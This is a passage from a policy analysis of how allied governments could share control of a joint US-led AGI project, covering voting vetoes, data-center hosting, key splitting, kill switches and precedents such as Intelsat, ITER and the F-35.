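But the list does not mention the start or size of a training run. It also omits permission to train a model outside the project above the limit of 10²⁷ operations, and changes to that limit. If these count as ordinary decisions, the United States could approve a large run by an American company and refuse one by Mistral or Cohere. It could also lower the limit to cover smaller European and Canadian models.

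The partners could also disagree about what "deploy" means. A laboratory can use a new model to speed up its own research long before releasing it to customers. An intelligence explosion could start during this period, and MacAskill wants the project to be able to pause for months if it does. If deployment means only release to customers, the allies would have no say until that period was over. They would be better off if each larger training run and the use of a new model for AI research counted as major decisions.

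The effect of a veto also depends on what happens when a vote fails. If the founders can't agree to release a model, it stays unreleased, so the veto helps whoever is more cautious. A veto over enforcement would protect a member that broke the rules. If the United States violated the treaty, for example, it could use its 52% of the votes to defeat any motion to punish it. The allies could ask for a clause that stops members from voting on their own cases. The United Nations Charter has such a clause for some Security Council votes on the peaceful settlement of disputes.

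Intelsat's negotiators faced the same problem. Their new treaty let an assembly of all member states give its opinion on regional satellite systems by a two-thirds vote. A letter published by the US State Department describes a disagreement over what would follow if a favourable opinion won less than two-thirds of the vote. The American delegation and others thought this would count as a negative finding, while the other reading was that a negative finding also needed two-thirds. American assurances to the European Space Conference depended on the answer, so it mattered to Europe's plans for its own satellites.

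### The American veto in the IMF

In the IMF, by contrast, the United States can't pass even an ordinary decision alone, but it can block the most important ones. These include changes to quotas and to the IMF's founding articles, and they need 85% of the votes. The United States has about 16.5%. Members' votes depend mainly on their quotas, which are the sums they subscribe.

A country can keep its veto as its share of the votes shrinks if the threshold for decisions rises. The United States held about a third of the votes when the IMF began. After its share had fallen towards 20%, members raised the threshold for amending the articles from 80% to 85%, which preserved the American veto. Intelsat's members instead wrote rules under which the United States could no longer block a decision by itself.

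| | US share of votes | Can the US pass ordinary decisions alone? | Can the US block major decisions alone? | Who else can block major decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat, 1964 | 61% | Yes | Yes | Allies with more than 26.5 points |
| Intelsat, 1973 | At most 40% | No | No | Any four governors with more than a third of the votes |
| IMF | About 16.5% | No | Yes | Members with more than 15% |
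| MacAskill's plan | 52% | Yes | Yes | Any four other founders |

The countries of the EU have about a quarter of the IMF's votes, so they could block major decisions too if they agreed. In a joint AI project, a rule like the IMF's would help the allies much more than a few more percentage points of equity. The United States would need support from some of them for every budget and training run. But it would be paying for about half the project, and MacAskill is probably right that it would refuse such a rule.

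The IMF's history also shows that an American administration may be unable to carry out what it has agreed to. In 2010 the members agreed to double the quotas and give China and other emerging economies a larger share. The Obama administration supported the reform, but Congress did not approve it until December 2015, and the other members could not avoid the delay. A joint AI project would need money from Congress for each large training run, so it could stall in the same way even after all nine governments had agreed.

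### Budgets, staff and daily management

COMSAT had more influence over Intelsat than its votes alone gave it, because it was the manager as well as the largest shareholder. It prepared the annual budgets, recommended the type of satellite, selected contractors and operated the system. Contracts worth more than $500,000 needed the other members' approval, but COMSAT wrote the proposals they voted on. The other members also had to honour the contracts COMSAT had signed before the treaty opened for signature, including its order for the first satellite.

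Two of the 1964 rules helped members with few votes because they gave rights that did not depend on a country's share. Any representative on the committee could require COMSAT to provide the information they needed to do their job. Members could also nominate technicians to help assess designs, though COMSAT had to agree to the choices.

An AI project would need stronger versions of both. Under MacAskill's plan, the founders would choose a laboratory by a major decision, and its staff would then select the training data, run the experiments and design many of the tests. When the founders voted on releasing a model, they would rely largely on evidence from the company that built it. A British or Japanese minister could refuse consent but would have trouble knowing when to do so. Allied engineers inside the laboratory, with access to the model and permission to report to their own governments,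 could make that vote much more useful.

Budgets would be harder for the allies to control. MacAskill's draft does not list budgets as major decisions, so the United States could approve a training run that the other founders couldn't afford. Intelsat's members had some protection against this. According to the UK Foreign Office text, they based their contributions on an estimated cost of $200 million, and no member had to pay towards costs above that. If the total would exceed $300 million, all the shareholders had to meet first. But when a member declined to pay extra, others could pay instead and take over part of its share.

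With AI, this could happen quickly. Suppose the eight allied founders pay $150 billion towards a first run that costs $1 trillion. If the next run costs $3 trillion and they contribute nothing, they will have paid $150 billion out of $4 trillion, so their share will fall from 15% to 3.75%. Under a rule based only on equity, they would lose three-quarters of their votes.

Six founders would still have to consent, because that test is based on the number of countries. If the eight allies spent another $150 billion to double their share to 30%, and the United States kept its 52%, it would still decide every ordinary question alone. An ally with limited money should therefore care more about which decisions are listed as major than about the size of its share.

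## Where would the data centers stand, and would that give the hosts control?

An ally with few votes might still have some control over the project if it hosted a data center. Hosting brings construction work, jobs and perhaps tax revenue. It also gives the host legal jurisdiction, so its courts and inspectors can make demands of whoever runs the site and, as a last resort, its police can go in and cut the power.

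A host country would gain less economically than the price of a data center suggests. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, cites an estimate that computing equipment makes up about 80% of the construction cost. Nearly every host would import that equipment, so a $10 billion site might bring about $2 billion of spending on buildings, cooling, wiring and labour. Tax could matter more in the long run if AI shifts income from wages to company profits. But international organisations usually pay no income tax to their hosts, so a joint project might bring in less tax than an ordinary Microsoft data center.

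A host might also have less jurisdiction over a joint project's data center than over a commercial one. A government can inspect a commercial data center and require its operator to work with local partners and keep certain data in the country. But treaties usually make the premises of an international organisation inviolable, which means the host's officials need permission to enter. A host that wanted to rely on its police would have to keep that clause out of the agreement or write an exception to it.

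### Two years in America, three and a half in Germany

The United States hosted about 75% of the world's high-performance AI computing in 2025, and the EU less than 5%, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The five largest AI data centers known to Epoch AI are all American. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, draws 1,246 megawatts for its computers, and the fifth-largest, a Microsoft site in Atlanta, draws 636. When the Carnegie study appeared in June 2026, Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers together seemed to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana. South Korea and Australia had no large site known to be operating.

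Allied countries have much bigger plans. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced sites of 3 gigawatts and 1 gigawatt in South Korea, and of 2.4 and 1.2 gigawatts in Canada. It projects 21 gigawatts for Europe by 2031. The sites under construction are smaller. *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026) reports that builders at Narvik in northern Norway are working on three buildings with a combined capacity of 100 megawatts and plan to finish in 2027. The developer, Nscale, is also waiting for grid capacity for other Norwegian sites, including one of 1 gigawatt.

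Nscale has had more trouble in England, where its £2 billion data center at Loughton in Essex can't get enough electricity. The site was supposed to house Britain's largest AI supercomputer. Euronews' *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (2026) reported the delay in September. Microsoft, the main tenant, pulled out in October, according to Slashdot's *Planned UK Data Center Delayed Until 2030s Over Power Grid Delays* (2026).

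The queue for the British grid explains much of this. The capacity that large users had requested rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts between November 2024 and June 2025, according to *Demand connections reform* by the law firm Burges Salmon. The firm attributes about 73 gigawatts to data centers, while the regulator Ofgem puts their share at 80 or more. For comparison, demand across Great Britain peaked at 45 gigawatts on a February day in 2026. Many of the requests are speculative, so Ofgem wants to discourage such requests by charging developers a fee. Elsewhere in Europe, builders could wait as long as six years for a connection, Hale (2026) reported in December in *European data center builders could be waiting six years to get connected*.

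Such delays matter more to a developer than the price of electricity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt American data center worth about 10 billion dollars over its life. Opening a year late would cost its owner about 550 million dollars, while paying double for electricity throughout would cost 441 million. A developer considering Norway or Quebec would therefore gain more from an early connection than from the low price of hydroelectricity there.

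The study also estimates that a major developer typically needs about 24 months to get from approval to the first running chips in the United States, 34 in the UK, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These are rough medians that leave out the search for land and early planning. US projects are faster partly because developers install gas turbines beside their data centers while they wait for a grid connection.

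The United States is an attractive site because it builds data centers quickly, but it could lose that advantage. If American projects took a year longer, they would earn less than projects in Finland and Canada. Legislators in several states, including Virginia and Georgia, have proposed blocking new data centers. Washington therefore has its own reasons to want some sites in allied countries, though it could also turn to the Gulf. The United Arab Emirates builds a data center in about 22 months, slightly faster than the United States, but Iran struck two Amazon data centers there in March 2026.

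### American companies on foreign soil

American companies would operate many of the sites in allied countries. Deloitte cites a finding that American and Chinese companies manage 90% of the world's AI compute. *Revealed* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026), written for the journalism group Investigate Europe, covers about 2,900 existing and planned data centers in Europe. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta run half of the 76 very large projects that produce almost a third of the industry's current emissions.

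An American company with a data center abroad has to obey two governments. In 2013 US prosecutors obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin, and Microsoft challenged it in a case that reached the Supreme Court. Congress settled the matter in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires cloud companies subject to American jurisdiction to hand over data they control, wherever they store it, when they receive a valid American order. They can object in some cases if obeying would break another country's law. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, a legal director of Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without French approval.

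The CLOUD Act concerns stored data, such as the questions a ministry has sent to a chatbot. Export controls give the US government more power over the models. The June 2026 cut-off barred users by nationality, so a Norwegian would have lost access to Anthropic's model even if it had been running in a data center in Norway.

Several parties can control different parts of one site, as at the Narvik data center. Nscale is a British company backed by the Norwegian group Aker. It shares management of the site with Nordkraft, a regional energy company, according to Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV*. OpenAI is the customer. Washington probably could not order Nordkraft to close the building, but it could order OpenAI to stop running a model there. It could also restrict spare parts and new chips.

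Norway could take over the site, but it might have chips and nothing to run on them. The Dutch government had a similar problem in 2025, when it took control of Nexperia but could not make the company's Chinese factories ship chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues likewise argue that a model on a local data center soon falls behind if its developer stops supplying new versions.

### How Japan gave up the ITER reactor

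If several allies wanted to host the same data center, they might settle it the way the members of ITER settled where to build their fusion reactor. In late 2003 the members were choosing between Rokkasho in northern Japan and Cadarache in southern France. China and Russia sided with the European Union, and the United States and South Korea sided with Japan, which split the six members evenly.

ITER needed all its members, so nobody wanted to outvote half of them. The project's own history describes 18 months of talks, with arguments over earthquakes and over how to move huge components about 100 kilometres from the coast to Cadarache. In November 2004 the European Commission suggested building the reactor with China and Russia alone. The members chose Cadarache unanimously in Moscow on 28 June 2005.

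The EU gave Japan generous terms for agreeing to let Europe host the ITER reactor. According to Physics Today's *Deal Puts ITER in Europe, Compensates Japan* (2005), the EU would pay half of the roughly $5 billion construction cost and the other five members 10% each. But Japan would receive 20% of the industrial contracts and provide 20% of the scientists, with the extra 10% coming out of the EU's share. The EU would also back Japan's candidate for director-general and a future Japanese bid to host the next reactor.

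The EU and Japan would each put about 440 million dollars into fusion research facilities in Japan, under a programme called the Broader Approach. Japan would contribute 500 million dollars to the reactor and receive contracts worth a billion dollars, as well as the 440 million dollars of European money for research at home. The extra 500 million dollars in contracts and the European research money together came to almost a fifth of the reactor's cost. That gives an idea of what the site was worth to the EU, although Japan had to do the work to earn the contracts.

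Japan received much of what it had bargained for. The first two directors-general were Japanese. The largest of the new facilities, a fusion machine at Naka called JT-60SA that is smaller than ITER, produced its first plasma in 2023, before ITER had produced any.

Besides contracts, France gained some legal power over ITER, because the treaty obliges the project to follow French law on nuclear safety. In January 2022 the French nuclear regulator used that power to hold up assembly of the reactor until it had answers about radiation shielding and the weight on the foundations. The host of an AI project could likewise ask that the project follow its rules on, for example, testing dangerous models, even if the site were otherwise immune from its law.

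The ITER bargain should be easier to copy for AI in one respect, since governments can divide data centers among several countries but couldn't divide a reactor. Staff posts might even be worth more than a site, because allied engineers inside the laboratory could tell their governments what a model can do. Japan wouldn't learn that from hosting a data center in Hokkaido. But such compensation works for a government that wants jobs, contracts or knowledge. None of ITER's members worried that France would seize the reactor and use it to dominate them. If Japan wanted data centers so that it could stop the United States from misusing AGI, no number of research institutes would be an adequate substitute.

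### Half the computers outside the United States

In his plan for Forethought, MacAskill wants to guard against the United States creating AGI with the allies' help and then taking full control of the data centers. He proposes putting half of the project's compute outside the United States, giving the leaders of all nine founders access to kill switches, and splitting the encrypted model weights among them.

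He puts the other half in America partly to persuade Washington to join and partly because electricity is cheaper there and the supply is easier to expand. The draft treaty places the foreign half "on the territory of a Founding Member country or countries". The United States is also a founding member, so this wording would allow that half to be built there too, and the allies should add "other than the United States".

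The allies would find it hard to build their half. Suppose the project needed 10 gigawatts, roughly twice as much as Leicht's allied laboratory. The eight other founders would have to provide 5 gigawatts, or 625 megawatts each if they shared it equally. Each would need a site almost as large as the world's fifth-largest AI data center today, and six times the size of the one at Narvik.

The allied sites would also open later. If every government approved its site in January 2027, at typical building speeds the first chips would start running in January 2029 in the United States and in July 2030 in Germany. In the meantime, the United States would hold most of the machines. The founders could agree not to start any large training run until the foreign sites were ready, but at the Carnegie study's rate, leaving 5 gigawatts of American capacity unused for a year would cost about 27 billion dollars.

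Even if the allies hosted half of the project's computing power, they would not have firm control over the project. If they shut down all of their data centers, the United States would still have the other half. A project that had been doubling its computing power every year would lose about a year's progress, and the US government could make up some of the loss by taking over private data centers at home.

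The hosts' control would also depend on what runs at each site. Training is faster when the chips are close together, so the project would probably train its models in America and use the foreign sites to answer customers' requests. This would meet MacAskill's 50% target, but the allies could interrupt only the service to customers, including their own hospitals and ministries. They could ask to host some of the training clusters, or ask that part of every large run depend on machines in their countries, though this would slow training.

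American officials would object that each extra site gives thieves another chance to steal the weights. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report that found developers may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing weights without government help. Every host would therefore need its own security service to protect its site, and the project would be only as secure as its least secure site.

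### Six pieces of a key

The founders could reduce the danger of theft by encrypting the stored weights and splitting the key. MacAskill suggests threshold secret sharing, a method the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

The simplest example splits a secret number, 7, between two people. A straight line starts at height 7 and climbs by the same random amount at each step, say 3, so it reaches 10 after one step and 13 after two. The first person gets the 10 and the second gets the 13. Together they can draw the line and follow it back to 7. Either of them alone has only one point, and lines through one point can start at any height, so neither has learned anything about the secret.

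To require six people, use a curve in place of the line:

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

Here *s* is the key, and the five other numbers are random. The first founder receives *f*(1), the second *f*(2), and so on up to *f*(9). Any six founders have six equations for six unknowns, so they can work out *s*. Five founders can't, because every possible key still fits their five points. (Real systems use the remainders left after division by a large prime number, which stops the size of the pieces from giving anything away.)

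Each piece is as large as the secret, and the weights might fill 10 terabytes, so dividing them this way would waste storage. The founders could instead encrypt the weights with an ordinary 32-byte key and divide only the key. Each founder could then store a full encrypted copy of the weights and a small piece of the key.

Under MacAskill's rule, any six of the nine founders could decrypt the model, which matches the founders' part of his two-thirds voting rule. But equity doesn't count toward rebuilding the key, so six allies could do it without the United States, even though the United States could block the same decision in a vote. Washington would probably insist on a second key, so that decrypting a stored copy required both its own key and the pieces held by, say, five of the eight allies.

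All this protects the model only while it is in storage. To run the model, a computer has to decrypt the weights and keep them in memory. The laboratory would need the decrypted weights almost constantly, for experiments, further training and serving customers. Once six founders had supplied their pieces, whoever operated the machines might be able to copy the decrypted weights, and would then no longer need the founders.

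Some newer chips can keep data encrypted whenever it is outside a protected area and let an outsider verify which software they are running. The founders could release the decryption key only to machines that passed this check. They would then have to trust the chip's designer, which would almost certainly be an American company, and the building's guards. In October 2025, researchers in the United States published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than 1,000 dollars to extract secrets from protected servers. The attack requires physical access to the server, which the government hosting the data center can get more easily than anyone else.

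### One government on the switch, or six

A kill switch could help where the key fails, because chips lose the contents of their memory when the power goes off. To start the model again, the operator would have to get the key back from the founders, unless it had already made a copy. MacAskill says the leaders of all the founding members should have access to the switches. He doesn't say whether one leader could use them alone.

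If any one founder could shut down the project with its own switch, each would have a veto over the whole project, which the voting rules give no ally. New Zealand, for example, could stop all work at any time, even if every other member wanted it to continue, or threaten to do so during an unrelated trade dispute. MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept such a switch.

Requiring several founders to act together makes them less likely to interrupt the project by mistake, but it also makes a seizure harder to stop. Suppose each of the nine founders has a 2% chance every year of using its switch without good reason, because of an error, a cyberattack or a political crisis. Suppose also that each of the eight allies has a 70% chance of acting in time if the United States seized the project. If the governments acted independently, the chances would be as follows.

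| Founders needed | Wrongful shutdown in a given year | Shutdown in time to stop an American takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | More than 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 99% |
| 6 | Almost zero | 55% |

Three looks far better than one or six, but governments don't act independently. The same false report could alarm several capitals at once, and Washington could pressure all the allies before it acted. Under Bostrom's signed-message scheme, six of nine countries must withhold their signals to halt the machines, so it has the weakness shown in the last row.

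A joint decision could also come too late. A 10-terabyte model would take about 13 minutes to copy over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection, and six governments could hardly check the evidence, wake their leaders and agree in that time. Once a copy existed outside the project, the switches would stop only the project's own computers. The model would keep running elsewhere, probably in one of the many private data centers in the United States.

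The most important switches would also be in American buildings under American guard. If the chips stopped only on command, a technician could prevent a shutdown by disconnecting the receiver. Chips that stop unless they keep receiving permission, as Bostrom proposes, would be safer because cutting the connection would shut them down. But a broken cable could also shut them down, and a government with plenty of time and its own engineers might find a way to alter the chips.

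MacAskill mentions a milder version, in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. Washington might accept this more readily, and an ally would be reluctant to destroy machines it had paid for. But if each founder's fraction matched its equity, each ally could destroy less than 2% of the chips, and all eight together only 15%.

### Stopping a model and using one

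Most of these arrangements would help an ally stop a model. Very few would let it use one.

| What an ally holds | Can it stop the model? | Can it use the model? |
|---|---|---|
| A data center on its soil | At that site only | Not without decrypted weights and people to run them |
| One of nine pieces of the key | Only with three other founders, and only when the operator next needs the key | No |
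| A kill switch it can use alone | Yes, unless a copy exists elsewhere | No |
| Decrypted weights and enough chips of its own | No | Yes |

The power to stop a model is useful against a government that might abuse it, but it does not help a country regain access to one. In June 2026, British users wanted a model that Washington had switched off, and a second off switch in London would not have brought it back.

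A host might still use the threat of a shutdown to bargain for access. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare hosts with the members of the oil cartel OPEC, and think that a host could do real harm if it could credibly take even a single-digit percentage of the world's AI infrastructure offline. In *Datacenter Delusions*, Leicht doubts that most countries buying compute are on course to gain strategic leverage from it. His doubts seem justified for a single host in a joint project. If eight hosts split the foreign half of the project's compute equally, each would hold about 6% of the total, and the operator could move much of a host's work elsewhere if it had spare machines. The eight could take half the project offline by acting together, but each would also lose the service it had joined to get.

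## How did allies fare in earlier projects led by the United States?

A vote, a key or a data center would protect an ally only if the United States respected it even when there was reason not to. Intelsat's members got the better terms that American negotiators had led them to expect, but their satellites carried telephone calls and posed no threat to anyone. Four other ventures are closer to frontier AI in secrecy, military value or cost: the wartime atomic bomb, a nuclear fleet planned for NATO in the 1960s, the F-35 fighter and the International Space Station. For each, it helps to ask what the United States promised its partners, what they held when the promise was tested, and what happened.

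### Britain's right to refuse the bomb

British scientists concluded in 1941 that an atomic bomb was feasible, before the American programme had properly started. By 1943 the American effort was far larger than the British one, and its managers had largely stopped sharing results with Britain. Roosevelt and Churchill repaired the partnership in a secret agreement at Quebec on 19 August 1943.

The *Quebec Agreement* (1943), published by Atomic Archive, required the United States and Britain to get each other's consent before using the bomb against a third party or telling a third party about it. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would agree on the programme of work and allocate scarce materials. Scientists working on the same problem would exchange everything they knew, but information about building and running large plants could be shared only under special arrangements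 approved by the committee. In return for the American spending, Britain let the US president decide its share of any industrial benefits after the war.

On paper, Britain had a veto over the project's most important decision, which is more than MacAskill's plan would give any single ally. Britain had very little other control over the project, because the factories, the uranium plants and the finished bombs were all in the United States.

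Churchill initialled his consent to the use of the atomic bomb against Japan on 1 July 1945. Three days later, Field Marshal Wilson told the Combined Policy Committee that Britain agreed, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945). Historians disagree about why Britain consented so readily. *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans, 2009) describes two older explanations. Britain's official historians thought that ministers knew they were too weak to object and hoped that agreeing would earn them cooperation after the war. Other historians thought that Churchill wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the Soviet Union.

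Hymans argues that both explanations treat Britain as a single decision-maker. Churchill kept the project from most of his cabinet and from his military chiefs, so hardly anyone could object. The three officials closest to him on the subject all had reservations, and one of them, the ambassador Lord Halifax, went to the American secretary of war on his own initiative to suggest giving Japan 48 hours' warning. Clement Attlee, who became prime minister days before Hiroshima, said he had known "absolutely nothing" about the bomb.

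Nobody can know whether Truman would have accepted a British refusal, but the episode shows how founders' votes in an AI project could go wrong. If the security rules let only a prime minister and two or three aides see a model's test results, the country's consent may depend on one person's enthusiasm.

### From partner to customer and back

The promises about postwar collaboration were vaguer. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that "full collaboration" for military and commercial purposes should continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments agreed to end it. In November 1945 Truman, Attlee and the Canadian prime minister signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation".

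Arneson describes what followed in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, an internal State Department history. When Attlee asked for help with Britain's own plutonium reactors, Truman replied that he had never understood the phrase to cover more than basic science. American negotiators also objected that a new agreement might have to be registered with the United Nations, where publicity could disrupt talks on international control of atomic energy. Congress settled the matter in August 1946 by passing the Atomic Energy Act, which closed off most exchange with any foreign country. Few members of Congress, if any, knew about the secret wartime agreements.

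Britain still held uranium. Under a temporary rule of July 1946, Britain and the United States split new ore equally. Britain's stocks grew well beyond its needs, to about 3,200 tons by late 1947, while American plants ran short. This uranium was a chokepoint like those ASML and TSMC control today, and the British cabinet told its negotiators not to ship any of it.

The British gave way within weeks. Under an informal arrangement of 7 January 1948, the United States got two years of ore from the Belgian Congo and most of what Britain had stockpiled beyond its operating needs. The Quebec Agreement lapsed, which ended Britain's right to veto the use of the bomb. Britain got an exchange of information in nine areas. Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State*, told a congressional committee that the exchange seemed "heavily loaded in our favor".

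He explained that the Americans had made clear that no Western country could feel secure if American bomb production suffered. Britain also badly needed the Marshall Plan, which Congress had not yet approved. The uranium was valuable, but the British government could not risk a quarrel with the country that protected and financed it.

Britain regained access to American nuclear technology by building its own weapons. It tested an atomic bomb in October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in November 1957, and in July 1958 it signed a treaty with the United States on exchanging nuclear technology and materials that is still in force. The American law that made the treaty possible allowed the exchange of weapon designs only with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" on its own. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 also helped, because it made Congress more willing to pool Western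 science.

The wartime partnership had made it easier for Britain to develop its own bomb. About twenty scientists from the British mission had worked at Los Alamos, and one of them, William Penney, went on to lead the British bomb project. Another, Klaus Fuchs, gave the bomb design to the Soviet Union. His arrest in February 1950 halted talks that might have restored cooperation years before it eventually resumed. One spy among the allied engineers in an AI laboratory could do as much damage.

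### A jointly owned fleet that nobody could fire alone

In December 1960 the United States offered to commit five submarines with 80 Polaris missiles to NATO if the Europeans could work out how to manage them, according to *The Multilateral Force debates* (Kustnetsov 2004). President Kennedy's version used surface ships instead. Members of this Multilateral Force would jointly own the ships and man them with crews of mixed nationality. They could fire the missiles only by unanimous vote, so the United States would keep its veto and every other member would gain one. Kennedy's envoy, Livingston Merchant, estimated that 25 ships would cost a little over $1.8 billion. By 1964 the plan was for West Germany to pay 40%, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Germany and MLF*.

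Few allies had asked for the fleet. In *Evidence of Satisfaction or Dissatisfaction in European NATO Countries*, Hughes (1963) reviewed the views of six non-nuclear allies for the State Department. Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Greece were fairly content to have no share in nuclear weapons, and Turkey had taken no position. Only West Germany was growing dissatisfied. American officials feared that it would eventually build its own bomb or join forces with France, and they intended the fleet to give it a reason to do neither.

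According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from February 1963, Kennedy doubted that the force could have "any real attraction" unless the United States gave up its veto, and he saw no justification for giving it up. He thought the Germans might lose interest once they realised how little they were getting for their money. Walt Rostow, one of his officials, disagreed. He thought the Germans trusted Washington more than they trusted London or Paris, and wanted the "first-class citizenship" that came with taking part.

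Gerard Smith, a State Department negotiator, looked for a compromise. In *Dictabelt from Mr Smith*, Smith (1963) suggested that the members could decide on production, deployment and perhaps targets without unanimity. He also thought the American veto was good for Europe, because the United States might start to withdraw if it could be outvoted. Like MacAskill's scheme, his kept the strictest rule for the gravest decision, which was whether to use the fleet. But no ally could have used the fleet on its own, and any ally could have blocked its use. The Germans worried that another European government might veto the defence of German territory.

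The unanimity rule also looked temporary, which raised German hopes and Soviet fears. The West German defence minister spoke openly of persuading the Americans to drop their veto once the fleet existed. *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque, 2017) recounts that the Soviet ambassador in Washington predicted the Germans would first replace unanimity with majority voting.

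The mixed crews worked well. From 1964 to the end of 1965, sailors from six allied countries made up about half the crew of an American destroyer, and they got on well. The plan did much worse politically. France threatened to leave NATO and disrupt the Common Market if Germany joined. Britain disliked the cost and proposed a different force built around its own bombers and submarines. The Soviet Union said it would sign a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons if Washington dropped the fleet.

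The president would also have needed the Senate's support. In December 1964 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told Lyndon Johnson that he knew of "not one hardened supporter" there (*Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs*). Bundy favoured pressing the British hard, but he also set out the case for moving more slowly, which would allow the plan a "gradual and ceremonial burial". Johnson lifted the deadline that month and stopped pressing the allies, and the fleet never sailed.

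### What consultation was worth

NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, set up in December 1966, replaced the fleet. It gave West Germany a seat in ministers' discussions of threats, forces and plans, but left every American warhead under American control. Alberque argues that this satisfied the Germans enough for Washington to conclude the non-proliferation treaty with Moscow.

The journal article *No Annihilation Without Representation* points out that the group in which allies had a seat dealt with peacetime policy and would have had no substantial part in a wartime decision to use nuclear weapons. In 1962 NATO's secretary general had proposed deciding on their use by weighted voting or through a small group of states, but the United States accepted neither. The guidelines NATO adopted that year instead tied consultation to the kind of attack. The allies would consult before using nuclear weapons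 against a limited attack. They also expected to consult if there was a large conventional invasion, but saw little chance of doing so after a nuclear strike.

Allies' right to be heard was weakest in the decisions with the highest stakes, because those decisions also left the least time for consultation. The same problem could arise in an AI project. If its operator found that someone was stealing the model weights, or that a model was improving itself within days, the United States would have the same excuse for acting before it consulted its allies.

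Some allies did better by negotiating directly with Washington about weapons on their own soil. Italy obtained a "dual-key" arrangement, under which neither government could launch the American missiles in Italy alone, and later gained a right of consent over the other nuclear weapons based there. Britain secured an agreement that the president and prime minister would jointly decide on the use of American nuclear forces from British bases.

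In 1983 British ministers considered asking for a second key to the new American cruise missiles but decided against it, because it would have looked like a loss of confidence in the United States. Britain may still have had a partial substitute. The crews were supposed to drive the missiles to firing areas beyond the base, which required the cooperation of the local authorities, and a US Senate report called this "an effective potential veto". The veto existed only because of how the missiles worked, and the crews could technically have fired them from inside the base.

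### The F-35: paying for a place in the queue

The F-35's partners paid for their places in the development programme, which began in 2001. Britain paid about 2 billion dollars and was the only country in the top tier. Italy paid about 1 billion and the Netherlands 800 million for the second tier, while Turkey, Canada, Australia, Norway and Denmark paid between 125 and 175 million each for the third. The money bought posts in the programme office and influence over requirements. Companies still had to compete for contracts, whereas Japan's deal over ITER guaranteed it some.

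Britain's 2 billion dollar contribution to the F-35 did not guarantee it enough access to the aircraft's software to maintain and upgrade its own jets without asking permission. In March 2006 Lord Drayson, the minister for defence procurement, told a US Senate committee that Britain would not buy the aircraft without this access. Britain was then planning to order up to 138, so this was a serious threat. In May President Bush and Tony Blair announced that Britain would have "operational sovereignty" over its fleet, and in December Drayson signed Britain up to the production phase.

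The phrase meant less than it seemed to. In 2009 the head of the programme's international affairs said that no partner, including Britain, would get the source code. British specialists can load the aircraft with their own data on enemy radars and missiles, but they do it in a laboratory on an American air force base in Florida. This is more access than most customers have, and Britain got it by threatening to leave the programme when it had not yet bought any aircraft.

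Turkey was treated more harshly in the F-35 programme. It had planned to buy 100 aircraft and had spent about 1.4 billion dollars, and its companies made more than 900 parts for the jet. In July 2019 it received a Russian air-defence system that American officials believed could collect data on the F-35. The United States removed Turkey from the programme within a week. Turkey had formally accepted its first jet in Texas a year earlier, but its aircraft had stayed in the United States for pilot training, and the US Air Force later bought several of them.

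Making parts for the project delayed Turkey's full removal but did little to protect its place. The Pentagon expected to spend 500 to 600 million dollars on finding new suppliers, and it kept taking Turkish parts for more than two years after the expulsion. Unlike the sudden cut-off in June 2026, the expulsion followed well over a year of warnings from American officials, and Turkey could have kept its place by cancelling the Russian order.

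The other members of the F-35 programme have worried about their position since March 2025, when President Trump paused military aid to Ukraine. European newspapers asked whether the Pentagon could switch off an ally's F-35s remotely. The programme office replied, "There is no kill switch," in a statement that Lockheed Martin reproduces in *There Is No Kill Switch*. Trevithick and Rogoway (2025), in *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, accept this but argue that the United States could quickly make a foreign fleet useless without one. The aircraft relies on American software updates and spare parts (Breaking Defense, 2025). Portugal and Canada began to reconsider their plans to buy it, according to Fortune (2025).

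Only Israel may run a fully independent support system for its F-35s, according to The Aviationist's *The F-35 'Kill Switch'* (2025). Israel never belonged to any of the three partner tiers, so it got this freedom through a separate political bargain. Britain paid the most of any ally towards development and got less freedom. The F-35 therefore offers little evidence that a larger equity share in a joint AI project would bring a partner more independence.

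Unlike access to a model through an API, a British or Norwegian F-35 would keep working for weeks or months after the updates stopped, which would give its owner time to negotiate.

### Shares of a space station

On the International Space Station, a published formula allocates rights of use according to what each partner contributes. Fifteen governments signed the current agreement in 1998: the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and eleven European countries. Each partner owns what it supplies and keeps legal jurisdiction over it. Russia keeps all rights to use its own section. The other partners divide the use of theirs as follows.

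| | United States | Europe | Japan | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American laboratory | 97.7% | – | – | 2.3% |
| European laboratory | 46.7% | 51% | – | 2.3% |
| Japanese laboratory | 46.7% | – | 51% | 2.3% |
| Crew time and other shared resources | 76.6% | 8.3% | 12.8% | 2.3% |

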